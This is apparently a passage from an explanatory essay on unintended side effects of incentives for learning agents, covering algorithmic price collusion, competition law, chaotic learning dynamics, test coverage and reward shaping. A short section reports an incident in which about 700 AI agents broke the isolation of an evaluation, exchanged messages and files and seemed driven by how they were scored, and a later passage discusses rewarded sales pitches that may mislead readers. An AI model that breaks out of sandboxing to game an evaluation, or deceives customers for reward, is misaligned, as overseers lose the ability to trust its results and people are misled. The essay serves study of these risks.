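In the 2020 version, margins (the gap between the pump price and the wholesale cost) rose by 9% on average at adopting stations that had competitors, with no such rise at stations that had no local competitor. In areas with exactly two stations, margins rose by 28% if both adopted and did not change if only one did. For a station with a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise is a little over 2 cents.

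The most informative comparison is between one adopter and two. If the software only helped stations predict demand, a lone adopter and a local monopolist should also have benefited. Margins also took about a year to rise after both stations had adopted, which fits gradual learning. But Assad and colleagues could not inspect the software, so they can't tell whether it learned to retaliate, followed rules a person wrote, or merely reacted so quickly that undercutting stopped being worthwhile.

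### What the law prohibits

American and European competition law mainly targets agreements between companies. If two programs separately learn to charge high prices, there may be no agreement to prosecute, even though customers pay the same as they would under a cartel.

Most of the cases and laws of 2025 and 2026 concern competitors that use the same software. In August 2025, a US appeals court ruled in *Gibson v. Cendyn* that Las Vegas hotels had not restrained trade merely by each licensing the same company's pricing software. The claim before the court did not involve hotels agreeing with each other or pooling confidential data. In November 2025, the US Department of Justice proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents. The settlement would stop the software from using competitors' current private data to set rents, and any private data used to train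 it would have to be at least a year old.

A California law that took effect in January 2026 went further. It covers pricing algorithms that draw on competitors' data and are used by two or more parties. It prohibits using them as part of an agreement to restrain trade and coercing others into adopting the prices they recommend. None of this clearly applies to the situation that Calvano and colleagues simulated, in which each seller runs its own program, sees only public prices and has no agreement with the others.

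### The Hugging Face incident

In August 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported on the Hugging Face intrusion described at the start of Brennan and colleagues' paper. About 700 agents took part. They belonged to a group of about 1,200 that were supposed to be isolated from each other but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR judged that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the evaluation scored them, not in stealing the answers. The report does not establish which training incentives, if any, caused this behaviour.

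### What can each kind of evidence show about cause?

Random assignment in Haifa is good evidence that the fine caused more lateness, but it can't show why, because the notice changed several things at once, including the price of being late and what parents knew about the consequences. A laboratory experiment can separate these. The Japanese experiment changed only what would happen to others and left each participant's own payoffs the same, so any change in cooperation could not have come from fear of being fined.

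People may behave differently in the laboratory than they do outside it. They know that researchers are watching, they usually deal with anonymous strangers, and they may not resemble the people a policy is for. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes mention participants who said they had never given to charity and then gave 65% of their experimental money to one.

Even so, behaviour in games can predict behaviour outside them. Shrimp fishers in Brazil cut holes in their traps that let young shrimp escape, and larger holes preserve the stock for everyone. Fishers who were more patient and cooperative in experiments cut larger holes, which suggests that the games measure a real motive. This finding does not show whether a payment that weakens the motive in a game would also weaken it when they fish, which Bowles and Polanía-Reyes concede is difficult to test in natural settings.

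For pricing software, the simulation shows a mechanism and the petrol data suggest an effect, but nobody has shown that the mechanism produced the effect. A company could test this by giving the software to randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring stations and recording how it responds when one station cuts its price. The logs from the Hugging Face incident record the agents' actions in great detail, but there is no comparison group of agents trained with different rewards and placed in the same evaluation.

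## Why are side effects hard to identify before they occur?

Even a complete record of what agents did, like the logs from the Hugging Face incident, may not show why they did it. This makes prediction difficult, because agents that behave identically today can respond differently to a new incentive. *Rapid environmental change in games* (Trimmer, Barrett and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a simple model of animals that compete for food.

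### Three populations that look the same

The model is the hawk-dove game, another name for the Snowdrift Game. Two animals meet over a resource worth $V$. Hawks fight for it and doves don't. If two hawks meet, the fight costs them $C$ between them. The average payoffs to the animal on the left are:

| | Meets a hawk | Meets a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

Hawks and doves do equally well when the share of hawks is $V/C$. If $V = 1$ and $C = 2$, animals play hawk half the time, and their average payoff is 0.25.

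Trimmer and colleagues describe three ways for a population to reach this balance. Half the animals could be born hawks and the other half doves. Every animal could choose at random, as if by tossing a coin. Or every animal could judge what the food is worth and play hawk with probability $V/C$. The three populations fight equally often and earn the same on average. These are their average payoffs immediately after the value of the food changes:

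| | V stays at 1 | V falls to 0.5 | V rises to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born hawks and doves | 0.25 | Hawks −0.125, doves 0.125 | Hawks 0.625, doves 0.375 |
| Coin-tossers | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Animals that judge the value | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |

The animals that judge the food's value cope best when food becomes poorer, because they fight less. When food becomes richer they fight more, and the extra fights harm them more than the better food helps them. No animal could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

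If $V$ is a reward, raising it by half doubles the coin-tossers' payoff and cuts the judges' payoff by a quarter. A penalty for fighting can have the opposite effect. Doubling the cost of fighting, $C$, to 4 raises the judges' payoff from 0.25 to 0.375, provided they adjust to it, and lowers the coin-tossers' payoff to zero.

The length of a trial matters too. When $V$ rises to 1.5, the average payoff among born hawks and doves doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. But the hawks now earn more than the doves, so they leave more offspring, and their share grows until it reaches 75% and everyone earns 0.1875, which is less than before $V$ rose. A short trial would show the large initial gain but miss the later loss.

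An observer who followed individual animals could pick out the born hawks and doves, since they never change. But the observer couldn't tell coin-tossers from judges without changing the value of the food from 1, which means trying out the incentive. Researchers who study people have a similar difficulty. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, a 2023 paper on a benchmark for learning agents, mentions earlier work on human play in which many different models of an opponent corresponded to the same behaviour.

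### When a new policy changes the pattern

Economists often estimate a relationship from past data and use it to predict what a new policy will do. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that this is invalid in general. In slightly simplified notation, the models he criticised have the form

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta)$$

where $y_t$ is the state of the economy, $x_t$ is the policy and θ is a set of numbers estimated from the past. To predict the effect of a new policy, the economist changes $x_t$ and keeps θ fixed. But θ summarises how people make decisions, and their decisions depend on what they expect the policy to be. A new policy can therefore change θ as well.

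One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Suppose a machine costs 100, loses 15% of its value in a year, and ties up money that costs the firm 14% a year. Having the machine for a year then costs 100 × 1.14 − 85 = 29. A credit of 10 lowers the price of a new machine to 90, and the price of a used one falls in proportion for as long as buyers can get the credit. Leaving other taxes aside, Lucas's formula gives these annual costs:

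| Policy | Annual cost of the machine |
|---|---|
| No credit, and none expected | 29.0 |
| Permanent credit | 26.1 |
| Occasional credit, in a year without it | 30.7 |
| Occasional credit, in a year with it | 17.6 |

The occasional credit lasts one year and is then unavailable for five years on average. A firm that buys during that year pays 90 for a machine that will be worth 85 a year later, when new ones cost 100 again. In a year without the credit, firms have a reason to wait. Introducing a permanent credit lowers the annual cost by 2.9, while making the occasional one available lowers it by 13.1, about 4.5 times as much. In Lucas's model, the amount of equipment that firms want rises in proportion to this reduction. An economist who treated the occasional credit as permanent would therefore underestimate its effect by the same factor. Lucas expects the true ratio to be somewhat smaller,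 because his model assumes that firms adjust fully within a year.

He also warns that accurate short-term forecasts don't make a model suitable for judging new policies. Forecasters keep their models accurate by re-estimating them as behaviour drifts, but re-estimation doesn't tell them how behaviour would change under an untried policy.

The argument applies most strongly to people who understand the policy and plan ahead. It applies least to born hawks, whose behaviour doesn't change in the short run, so a prediction that kept their behaviour fixed would be right for a while. A designer needs to know how quickly agents will adjust, which is hard to learn from data gathered under one policy.

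Lucas thinks prediction is still possible when people know the rule that a policy follows, because an economist can recalculate their best response to it. If officials make unannounced changes with no clear pattern, the response depends on what people guess, and Lucas thinks no conceivable model could forecast it. He concludes that a government that wants to predict how citizens will respond to a policy should tell them what rule it follows. The parents in Haifa learned the price of being late from a notice, but had to guess what else it implied.

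### Learning that never settles

Even if a designer knows the payoffs and how the agents learn, finding the equilibria may not be enough to predict side effects. There can be several equilibria, as in the River Crossing Dilemma, and learning may not lead to any of them.

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, simulated two learners who play rock-paper-scissors repeatedly. Each has a probability of playing each move and gradually raises the probability of moves that do better than average:

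$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,\big[(Ay)_i - x \cdot Ay\big]$$

Here $x_i$ is the first player's probability of playing move $i$, $y$ is the second player's set of probabilities and $A$ is the table of payoffs. The first term in the brackets is the average payoff of move $i$ against the second player, and the second is the first player's average payoff across all moves. The second player learns in the same way.

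In the version of rock-paper-scissors that Sato and colleagues studied, a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and a tie gives one player ε and takes ε from the other. For every value of ε they used, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time.

When ties had a payoff of zero, the players' probabilities circled the equilibrium regularly without settling on it. With ε at 0.25 or 0.5, some starting points still led to regular motion, but others led to chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. For one starting point with ε at 0.25, the gap between two nearly identical histories grew by a factor of about $e^{0.049}$ per unit of time. At that rate, an error of one in a million in a player's probabilities grows to 0.1 after about 235 units of time. Measuring the probabilities a million times more accurately delays this only until about 517 units.

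The reward for a tie works like a small incentive. It leaves the equilibrium unchanged but makes some of the learning unpredictable. Some forms of reward shaping provably preserve the equilibria, but that doesn't guarantee that agents learn to play one.

This is a numerical result for one idealised learning rule, in which players never forget or make mistakes. Relaxing either assumption can change the result. Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty (2023), in *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, found that mistakes in learning can remove the chaos and lead players to the equilibrium, but can also produce chaos. *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (2022) reports that forgetting can prevent chaos when agents compete for congested resources.

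People may not reach the equilibrium even when they reason about each other's choices. In *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning*, Frey and Goldstone (2013) had groups play a game similar to rock-paper-scissors that rewards players for thinking exactly one step ahead of the rest of their group. The groups kept cycling through the choices, which doesn't fit any fixed equilibrium. But the cycles were regular, so an observer who had seen a few could probably have predicted the next.

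### Games with many moves or many players

Rock-paper-scissors might be a special case, so Galla and Farmer (2013), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated two-player games at random. In the simulations described in Galla and Farmer's 2011 preprint of the paper, each player had 50 possible moves and kept a running score for each:

$$Q_i(t+1) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(t) + \sum_j \Pi_{ij}\,y_j(t)$$

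The sum is the payoff that move $i$ would earn on average against the opponent's current play, and α is how much of the old score the player forgets each time. The player chooses move $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q_i}$, so a larger β makes the player favour high-scoring moves more strongly. In the rock-paper-scissors study, α is zero, so the player forgets nothing.

Galla and Farmer found that learning could converge to a single stable state, have a huge number of possible stable states, or become chaotic. It tended to settle when one player's gain was close to the other's loss and memories were short. It tended not to settle when the players' payoffs were unrelated and memories were long. In the most complex cases, a player could almost never use a move for long periods and then suddenly become very likely to use it.

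Some simulations followed a complicated path for a long time before abruptly settling. In the chaotic ones, payoffs changed in bursts separated by quiet periods. If a test covered only a quiet period, the system could easily appear stable, much as the volatile scores of Barnes and colleagues' river-crossing agents might look steady over a short enough stretch.

Galla and Farmer can predict which kind of behaviour a game is likely to produce from how the players' payoffs relate to each other and the ratio of α to β, but they can't predict the path that chaotic learning will follow. They also conjecture that some games may be unlearnable for any algorithm. Random payoffs are a reasonable way to find out what is typical, although the games designers build usually have much more structure.

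More players can make learning less likely to settle. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) found that, in random games with many possible moves, the range of learning settings that leads to a stable state shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows. Faster learning can have a similar effect. In an example from *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, half the agents learn three times as fast as the others. The population settles if everyone learns slowly enough, but becomes unstable or chaotic as all the learning rates rise together.

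A different learning rule can reverse the conclusion about large groups. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) considers games with many players, relatively few moves each, and at least one equilibrium in which nobody randomises. It proves that a simple learning rule reaches such an equilibrium in all but a tiny fraction of these games. So the number of players alone doesn't determine whether learning settles.

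### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in a specific sense, no learning rule of a certain kind can reach equilibrium in every game. These rules map the players' current probabilities of choosing each action smoothly to their next ones, without randomness or memory of earlier play. A point, meaning one set of probabilities for all the players, is recurrent if they can return to it with the help of arbitrarily small nudges along the way. For at least one game, no rule of this kind makes the recurrent points exactly the Nash equilibria.

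The game has two players with three moves each, and its equilibria form a closed loop. If every point in the space of possible probabilities flowed smoothly into the loop, that space would need to have a hole, as the loop does. It has no hole, so the points cannot all flow into the loop this way. Whatever rule the players follow, from some starting points they will cycle, come to rest somewhere other than an equilibrium, or leave an equilibrium they had reached.

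Leaving an equilibrium is the mildest of these failures. A rule that sends players from any starting point straight to one chosen equilibrium never cycles or stops at a point that isn't an equilibrium, but it makes players leave any other equilibrium they start at. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) stress that this rule succeeds in every game under a simpler definition of convergence. The theorem is therefore weaker than the summary "learning cannot reach equilibrium" suggests.

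The game is also degenerate, meaning its payoffs contain exact coincidences that almost any small change would remove. Degenerate games still matter to designers because incentives can create such coincidences. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, a reward of exactly 1 makes cooperating and defecting equally good against any opponent, so every combination of choices is an equilibrium. But the theorem doesn't cover that game. Milionis and colleagues also extend their result to approximate equilibria, where it still holds after small changes to the payoffs, but they again require the recurrent points to match the whole set.

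The rule that moves directly to an equilibrium is hard to use in practice because the equilibrium has to be found first. No efficient method for finding one is known, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that any rule guaranteed to converge in every game must be similarly hard to follow, even for a single step, but they prove this only for two families of rules.

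Learning settles in some classes of game, at least under certain rules. Biggar and colleagues list three: potential games, two-player zero-sum games, and two-player games in which one player has only two moves. In a potential game, a single quantity rises whenever an agent improves its payoff by changing only its own action, such as when every agent receives the group's total reward. *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* cites a proof that one noisy learning rule, stochastic fictitious play, also converges in certain games with a stable mixture of all the moves, and in supermodular games, where each agent wants to do more of something when the others do more of it.

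Learning in zero-sum games is predictable only under suitable learning rules, since the chaotic version of rock-paper-scissors was zero-sum. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* finds that learning tends to be easier to predict when agents' incentives are aligned than when they conflict strongly. Predictable learning can still end badly, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a potential game in which agents settle on mutual defection.

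### How many tests would be enough?

If a designer can't work out by analysis what agents will do, they can run the agents and observe them. Ten agents with five strategies each have $5^{10}$ = 9,765,625 joint choices. At one second per test, trying each once would take 113 days. If the agents are interchangeable, so that only the number using each strategy matters, there are 1,001 combinations, which would take 17 minutes. With twenty agents, testing would take about three million years, or about three hours if the agents are interchangeable.

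Agents that react to each other usually have far more than five possible strategies. In Calvano and colleagues' simulation, each pricing program chose among 15 prices after seeing both sellers' previous prices, which could form 225 different pairs. A fixed rule assigns one price to each pair, so each program had $15^{225}$ possible rules, a number with 265 digits.

Fortunately, nobody needs to test every combination, because training makes most of them extremely unlikely. The more practical approach is to repeat the whole process and look for anything unexpected. If an effect occurs in a share $p$ of runs, then $n$ independent runs all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$:

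| Effect occurs in | Missed by 5 runs | Missed by 100 runs | Missed by 300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of runs | 33% | Almost never | Almost never |
| 1% of runs | 95% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.1% of runs | 99.5% | 90% | 74% |

The Energy Society had five runs in each setting, which is enough to notice common effects but not rare ones. If a side effect occurs in 1% of groups, a company that deployed 10,000 groups of agents should expect it in about 100 of them.

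The table's figures hold only if the runs are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose training goes wrong in 1% of cases and always produces the side effect when it does. A designer who trains one system and runs it 300 times has a 99% chance of missing the problem, rather than the 5% chance they would have if the runs were independent. To reduce that chance, the designer would have to repeat the training, which takes far more computation than repeating the test. Runs of agents built on the same language model also share that model's peculiarities.

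Observing an effect also doesn't show that the incentive caused it. If an effect occurs in 1% of runs without a reward and 2% of runs with it, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 2,300 runs of each kind, by a standard calculation.

### Outcomes that nobody recorded

All these calculations assume that someone would recognise the side effect if it occurred. But a test can show only what its designer chose to record. Anyone who recorded only average payoffs in Sato and colleagues' game would have missed the chaos, because every path has the same average payoff over time as the equilibrium. The fitness scores in the River Crossing Dilemma also did not show which agents could no longer build a bridge.

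Measuring the right outcome for individuals instead of for the group can be just as misleading. Trimmer and colleagues describe an experiment on quail kept in groups. When breeders selected the individual birds that laid the most eggs, they also selected for aggression, and the resulting groups did significantly worse than those bred by selecting whole groups. The chosen birds may have laid more eggs partly at their neighbours' expense.

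Side effects can be hard to identify even when designers record everything. If a designer compares 100 unrelated outcomes with and without an incentive, and treats any result below the usual 5% threshold as real, about five will look like side effects by chance. A stricter threshold removes most of these false alarms but makes real effects harder to detect. Some outcomes also fall outside the test, such as whether the sales pitches in El and Zou's study misled their readers.

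### Unforeseeable, or just unexamined?

Some side effects can't be predicted in detail by any realistic means. One example is the exact path of chaotic learning, and Lucas would add people's response to a policy change they have no way to interpret. However, *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023) reconstructed the learning process in a chaotic version of rock-paper-scissors from limited data, and the reconstruction produced an overall pattern of play almost indistinguishable from the original. A designer with such a reconstruction could learn that play will fluctuate, and over what range, without knowing what any player will do on a given day.

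Other effects are predictable in principle but would take too much testing to find, such as a fault that appears in one training run out of a thousand. Many of the side effects in earlier sections would have taken much less effort to find. Kerr's insurance company could have compared what it paid for excellent work with what it paid for attendance. The tax avoidance in the AI Economist can be predicted by adding up the tax on two periods of income.

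Reported cases can make side effects look more foreseeable than they are, because people write about the ones they noticed and could explain, and almost any result looks obvious once explained. What a designer should do next depends on why an effect is hard to foresee. More thought and better measurements can uncover an effect that nobody looked for. But if the learning itself is chaotic, more testing can only describe the range of outcomes, and it may be better to change the incentive or the way the agents learn so that their behaviour settles.

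## What can be established by analysis before any agent is run?

A designer can rule out one kind of side effect before running any agents, by adding a reward that provably leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged. The best-known method is potential-based reward shaping, which gives agents extra reward to help them learn faster.

### A bonus that cancels out

The designer gives each state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is higher for states that look promising. An agent that moves from $s$ to $s'$ then receives an extra

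$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ, the discount factor, is a number no greater than 1 that shrinks a reward for every step the agent has to wait for it. The researchers behind *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* used bonuses of this kind in KeepAway, a simulated football exercise, to encourage players to keep their distance from teammates or take on particular roles.

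Suppose an agent passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$. Its bonuses add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)] + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends on the agent's starting state, not its actions.

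Potential-based shaping prevents agents from going round in circles to collect the bonus. Suppose state A has a potential of 1, state B has a potential of 2, and γ is 0.9. Moving from A to B gives 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, and moving back gives 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1. With discounting, a round trip comes to 0.8 − 0.9 × 1.1 = −0.19, the same as standing still at A for two steps. A plain bonus of 0.8 for reaching B, with no penalty for leaving, would reward the agent for walking back and forth forever.

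Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that a potential-based bonus never changes which policies are best for a single agent. Devlin and Kudenko extended the result to several agents in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (2011). If the other agents' policies are fixed, the bonus changes an agent's total reward by the same amount whichever policy it follows. The agent's best response and the Nash equilibria therefore stay the same, however many agents receive a bonus.

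Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, prove that a bonus based on moves between states is sure to leave the equilibria unchanged in every game only if it is derived from a set of potentials. Their counterexample needs only three states. An agent can go straight from the first state to the third and earn 0.5, or go through the second and earn nothing. A bonus of 1 for entering the second state makes the detour worth 1, so the agent takes it. No set of potentials could produce this bonus, because both routes start and end in the same states but only one earns the extra 1. In many games, though, bonuses that aren't derived from potentials would still leave the equilibria unchanged.

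The guarantee has conditions that are easy to break. The potential must be zero wherever an episode ends, and the bonus must use the same γ as the learning algorithm. The early proofs also assumed that a state's potential stays fixed during learning, but *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) removed this restriction. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) covers more complicated bonuses and warns that at least one extension of the method keeps the first action of a run optimal but not necessarily the later ones.

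### The stag hunt

Keeping the same equilibria doesn't mean that agents will reach the same one. In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and a hare, which either can catch alone. Each payoff goes to the hunter on the left:

| | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hare | 3 | 3 |

If both hunt stag or both hunt hare, neither gains by switching alone. A hunter whose partner hunts stag with probability $p$ can expect $4p$ from the stag and 3 from the hare, so the stag is better only if $p$ is above 3/4. Two learners who start by choosing at random get an average of 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare, and will probably settle on the hare. If something leads both to try the stag 80% of the time early on, the stag averages 3.2, and they will probably settle on it.

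A potential-based bonus can have this effect. Suppose the stag lives in a forest and the designer gives the forest a potential of 2. With γ at 1, a hunter gains 2 on entering the forest and loses 2 when the hunt ends, so the totals in the table stay the same. But a learner that updates its estimates one step at a time registers the gain first, and it overvalues going to the forest until its estimates there also reflect the later loss. If both hunters keep returning long enough to meet there often, they learn that the stag is worth 4. Putting the potential on the hares' field instead could lead them to settle for hares, which are worth 3.

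Devlin and Kudenko prove that a learner with a potential-based bonus behaves exactly like one without it that starts with higher estimates for the states with high potential. The bonus therefore works like a set of first guesses. They also confirmed in experiments that it can change which joint policy the agents end up with. Earlier studies had found that good guesses made a better equilibrium more likely. A designer with a poor guess could get a worse one, with every condition of the theorem satisfied. (All this supposes that learning settles at all, which it may not.)

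### Learning the bonus automatically

Choosing potentials by hand requires some knowledge of the task. *ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) instead trains a neural network to produce the extra reward. The network is trained on pairs of short stretches of play to give more reward to whichever stretch earned more of the original reward. This training alternates with training the agents, which receive only the network's reward.

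Abboud and Gal prove that replacing one reward with another leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged if both rewards rank all courses of play in the same order and the environment is deterministic. A trained network only approximates that order. In one of their illustrations, the learned reward totalled 0.20 along the shorter of two routes to a goal and 0.22 along the longer one.

The method was tested on agents that had to find their way across a crowded 20 by 20 grid to a series of goals. An agent earned a reward of 0.01 for each waypoint it reached on its route, but received the accumulated reward only every 20 steps. With 16 agents and one of the two learning algorithms, the total original reward was 2,156 with the learned reward, compared with 1,307 with a hand-designed potential and 1,213 without shaping.

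However, the agents were barely reaching their goals. In a 256-step test, all 16 together reached about half a goal on average. They had learned to step back and forth, which earned the waypoint reward on roughly every other move. When the agents were made to explore much more during training, the figure rose to about eight goals. Abboud and Gal published this figure only for their own method, so we can't tell whether agents with no shaping did any better.

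Even a perfect version of the learned reward would not have fixed this. The original reward function already rewarded agents for going back and forth, and a new one that keeps the same ordering also keeps its mistakes.

### Why a penalty has to break the rule

A potential-based bonus is the wrong tool for changing which behaviour is in the agents' interest, because the theorem rules out intended changes as well as unintended ones. For example, such a bonus can't turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a game where cooperation is the best reply.

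It can't deter collisions either. Suppose γ is 0.95 and a robot's potential falls permanently by 0.4 each time it bumps into another robot. A collision immediately lowers its reward by 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38. On every later step, the formula raises its reward by −0.38 + 0.4 = 0.02. After discounting, these increases add up to 0.38, which cancels the penalty.

Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020), in *SAT-MARL*, used penalties of this size in a simulated factory where agents carried items between machines. They calculated each reward as a change in potential, but in most of their experiments they set γ to 1 in the bonus and 0.95 in the learning algorithm. A collision then took 0.4 from the agent's reward and nothing later restored it, so it was an ordinary penalty. With these penalties, four agents broke fewer rules and finished just as quickly. Eight agents also broke fewer rules but took longer,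 a side effect that testing only four would have missed. Adding some of the penalties later in training recovered part of the lost speed.

In one experiment, Ritz and colleagues met the conditions of the theorem, with γ at 1 throughout and a potential of zero at the end. Taken literally, this cancels every penalty and every reward for finishing a task when the episode ends. The factory had no other reward, so all behaviour would earn the same total. The agents still learned to do their jobs and obey an emergency stop, at least when the penalties were introduced gradually. Possibly the cancellation came too late for them to connect it with their actions. If so, the theorem correctly described their total rewards but was a poor guide to what they learned.

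### Penalising lost options

The penalties in the factory covered specific acts that the designers had thought of. A more general approach is to penalise an agent for reducing what others can still achieve, whatever it did to cause this. One way to write such a reward is

$$r_i - \lambda \sum_{j \ne i} \max\big(0,\; V_j(s_{\text{idle}}) - V_j(s')\big)$$

Here $r_i$ is the agent's ordinary reward, $V_j(s)$ is the reward agent $j$ could still expect from state $s$, $s'$ is the state the agent's action led to, and $s_{\text{idle}}$ is the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing. λ sets the size of the penalty. The ice cream agent from the first section would lose reward for pushing someone into the river, even if its designer had not anticipated pushing, because a person in a river has fewer options than one on the bank.

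The apple games show where this would help. In Harvest, an ordinary apple is worth 1 to whoever picks it, and if one agent leaves it, a neighbour will probably take it. Picking it therefore reduces the others' total reward by about 1. Picking the last apple in a patch deprives them of the whole patch, worth perhaps 20 apples. With λ at 0.5, an agent gains 0.5 from an ordinary apple and loses about 9 on the last one, so it picks ordinary apples and leaves the last. With λ at 2, it loses on every apple that a neighbour could reach, and a group of such agents could collect almost nothing even when apples are plentiful.

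In Clean Up, the problem is that nobody cleans the river, and the penalty would not change this. An agent that does nothing matches the idle state exactly, so its penalty is zero. Comparing against a state in which the agent does its share of the cleaning would fix this, but the designer would then have to decide what that share is.

The designer also needs to know $V_j$, which depends on what the other agents want and how they will behave. A designer who doesn't know their goals can average over many possible ones, but this makes the agent protect options that nobody cares about. If the other agents are still learning, a value estimated today may be wrong next week.

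### Who caused a joint side effect?

When several agents do harm together, a penalty has to be divided among them. Ritz and colleagues mention an established method that measures an agent's contribution as the difference between the group's reward and what that reward would have been if the agent had taken some default action instead.

Suppose a patch has two apples left, and the group will lose 20 future apples if the patch dies. Two agents pick one apple each, and it dies. If either agent had left its apple, the patch would have survived, so each agent's contribution to the harm is 20. The contributions add up to 40, twice the actual harm.

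Suppose a patch has one apple left and two agents are racing for it. The winner picks the apple and the patch dies, which loses the group 20 apples. If the winner had held back, the other agent would have taken the apple, so by this method the winner's contribution to the loss is zero. The loser's contribution is also zero. A fine equal to each agent's contribution would therefore give neither any reason to stop racing.

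The Shapley value, a standard tool in game theory, avoids both results. It adds the agents one at a time, records how much the harm grows with each, and averages this over every possible order. In both patches it assigns 10 to each agent, so the total equals the actual loss. An agent that drops out of the race avoids a fine of 10. But the loser of the race also owes 10 for an apple it never got. This makes sense as a deterrent but would seem odd as compensation.

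The calculation requires an estimate of the harm for every subset of agents, which means 1,024 estimates for ten agents and more than a million for twenty. Each estimate is a prediction about what the remaining agents would have done, so the designer needs a good model of the agents as well as the orchard.

### How selfish can agents be?

Instead of penalising harm, a designer can give agents a stake in each other's success. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, measure how large this stake has to be. Each of $n$ agents keeps a share $s$ of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so it ends up with

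$$R'_i = s R_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j$$

The self-interest level of a game is the largest share of their rewards that agents can keep while all of them still prefer to cooperate. If the level is high, agents need little extra incentive to cooperate.

For a simple game, we can calculate on paper how much reward players must share to make cooperation the better choice. Suppose each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section keeps a fraction *s* of its own reward and gives the rest to the other. Against a cooperator, cooperating still yields 1 after sharing, while defecting yields 2*s* − (1 − *s*) = 3*s* − 1. Cooperating is therefore better if *s* is below 2/3, and the calculation against a defector gives the same threshold. If the temptation to defect rises from 2 to 2.5, each player must keep less than 4/7 of its reward, or about 57%.

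Longer games are too complicated to analyse this way, so Willis and colleagues had to train agents in environments from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test games. They first trained agents that kept 100% of their rewards, then lowered that share in stages until the group's total reward was close to its highest level.

In Commons Harvest, a version of Harvest with seven agents, the level was between 0.29 and 0.33. The group's average total rose abruptly from 295 when agents kept 33% of their rewards to 540 when they kept 29%. An agent that keeps 29% and splits the rest equally among the other six values each neighbour's apple at about 40% of its own. Selfish agents did well in groups of two to four, but groups of five or more stripped the orchard, so a designer who tested only groups of four would have seen no need for sharing.

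For Clean Up, also with seven agents, the estimate was between 0.25 and 0.29, which suggests a slightly harder dilemma than Commons Harvest, but this difference depends on the significance threshold. Willis and colleagues counted a result as worse if its p-value was below 0.1, and the p-value for a share of 29% was 0.06. The usual threshold of 0.05 would have given the same estimate for both games. Each stage had only five training runs.

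Prior training also matters. Agents that had trained alone, and had no selfish habits towards others, learned to cooperate even when they kept a little more of their reward than the self-interest level, though more slowly. Sharing also changed how the agents divided their work. In one Clean Up run, an agent cleaned full-time, picked no apples and was rewarded only through its share of the apples others picked.

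The third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma, because even a purely selfish agent does better by eating green mushrooms than red ones. An agent gets more at first from a red mushroom, which gives it 1, than from a green one, which gives 2 split among all five agents, or 0.4 each. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green gains later, when the others eat the new green ones. Agents without gradual training missed this because the benefit came so much later. Sharing rewards slightly lowered the group's total. Anyone who read the rules and added an incentive to be generous would have mistaken a learning problem for selfishness.

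### Drawing the incentives

A causal influence diagram shows which variables an agent might benefit from influencing. Squares stand for decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else. An arrow means that one variable directly affects another, except that an arrow into a square means the agent knows the value of the variable it comes from when it decides.

El and Zou's sales experiment is a small example. Its diagram has an arrow from a circle for the facts about the product to a square for the model's pitch. Further arrows run from the pitch to a circle for what the customer believes, from that belief to the purchase, and from the purchase to a diamond for the model's reward. Another circle, for the pitch's accuracy, has arrows into it from the facts and the pitch.

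The model could have an incentive to influence a variable only if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that variable, to its reward. The customer's belief is on such a path. The pitch also affects accuracy, but no arrow leads from accuracy to the reward, so the model has no incentive either to reduce accuracy or to preserve it. Any change in accuracy is a by-product of changing what customers believe.

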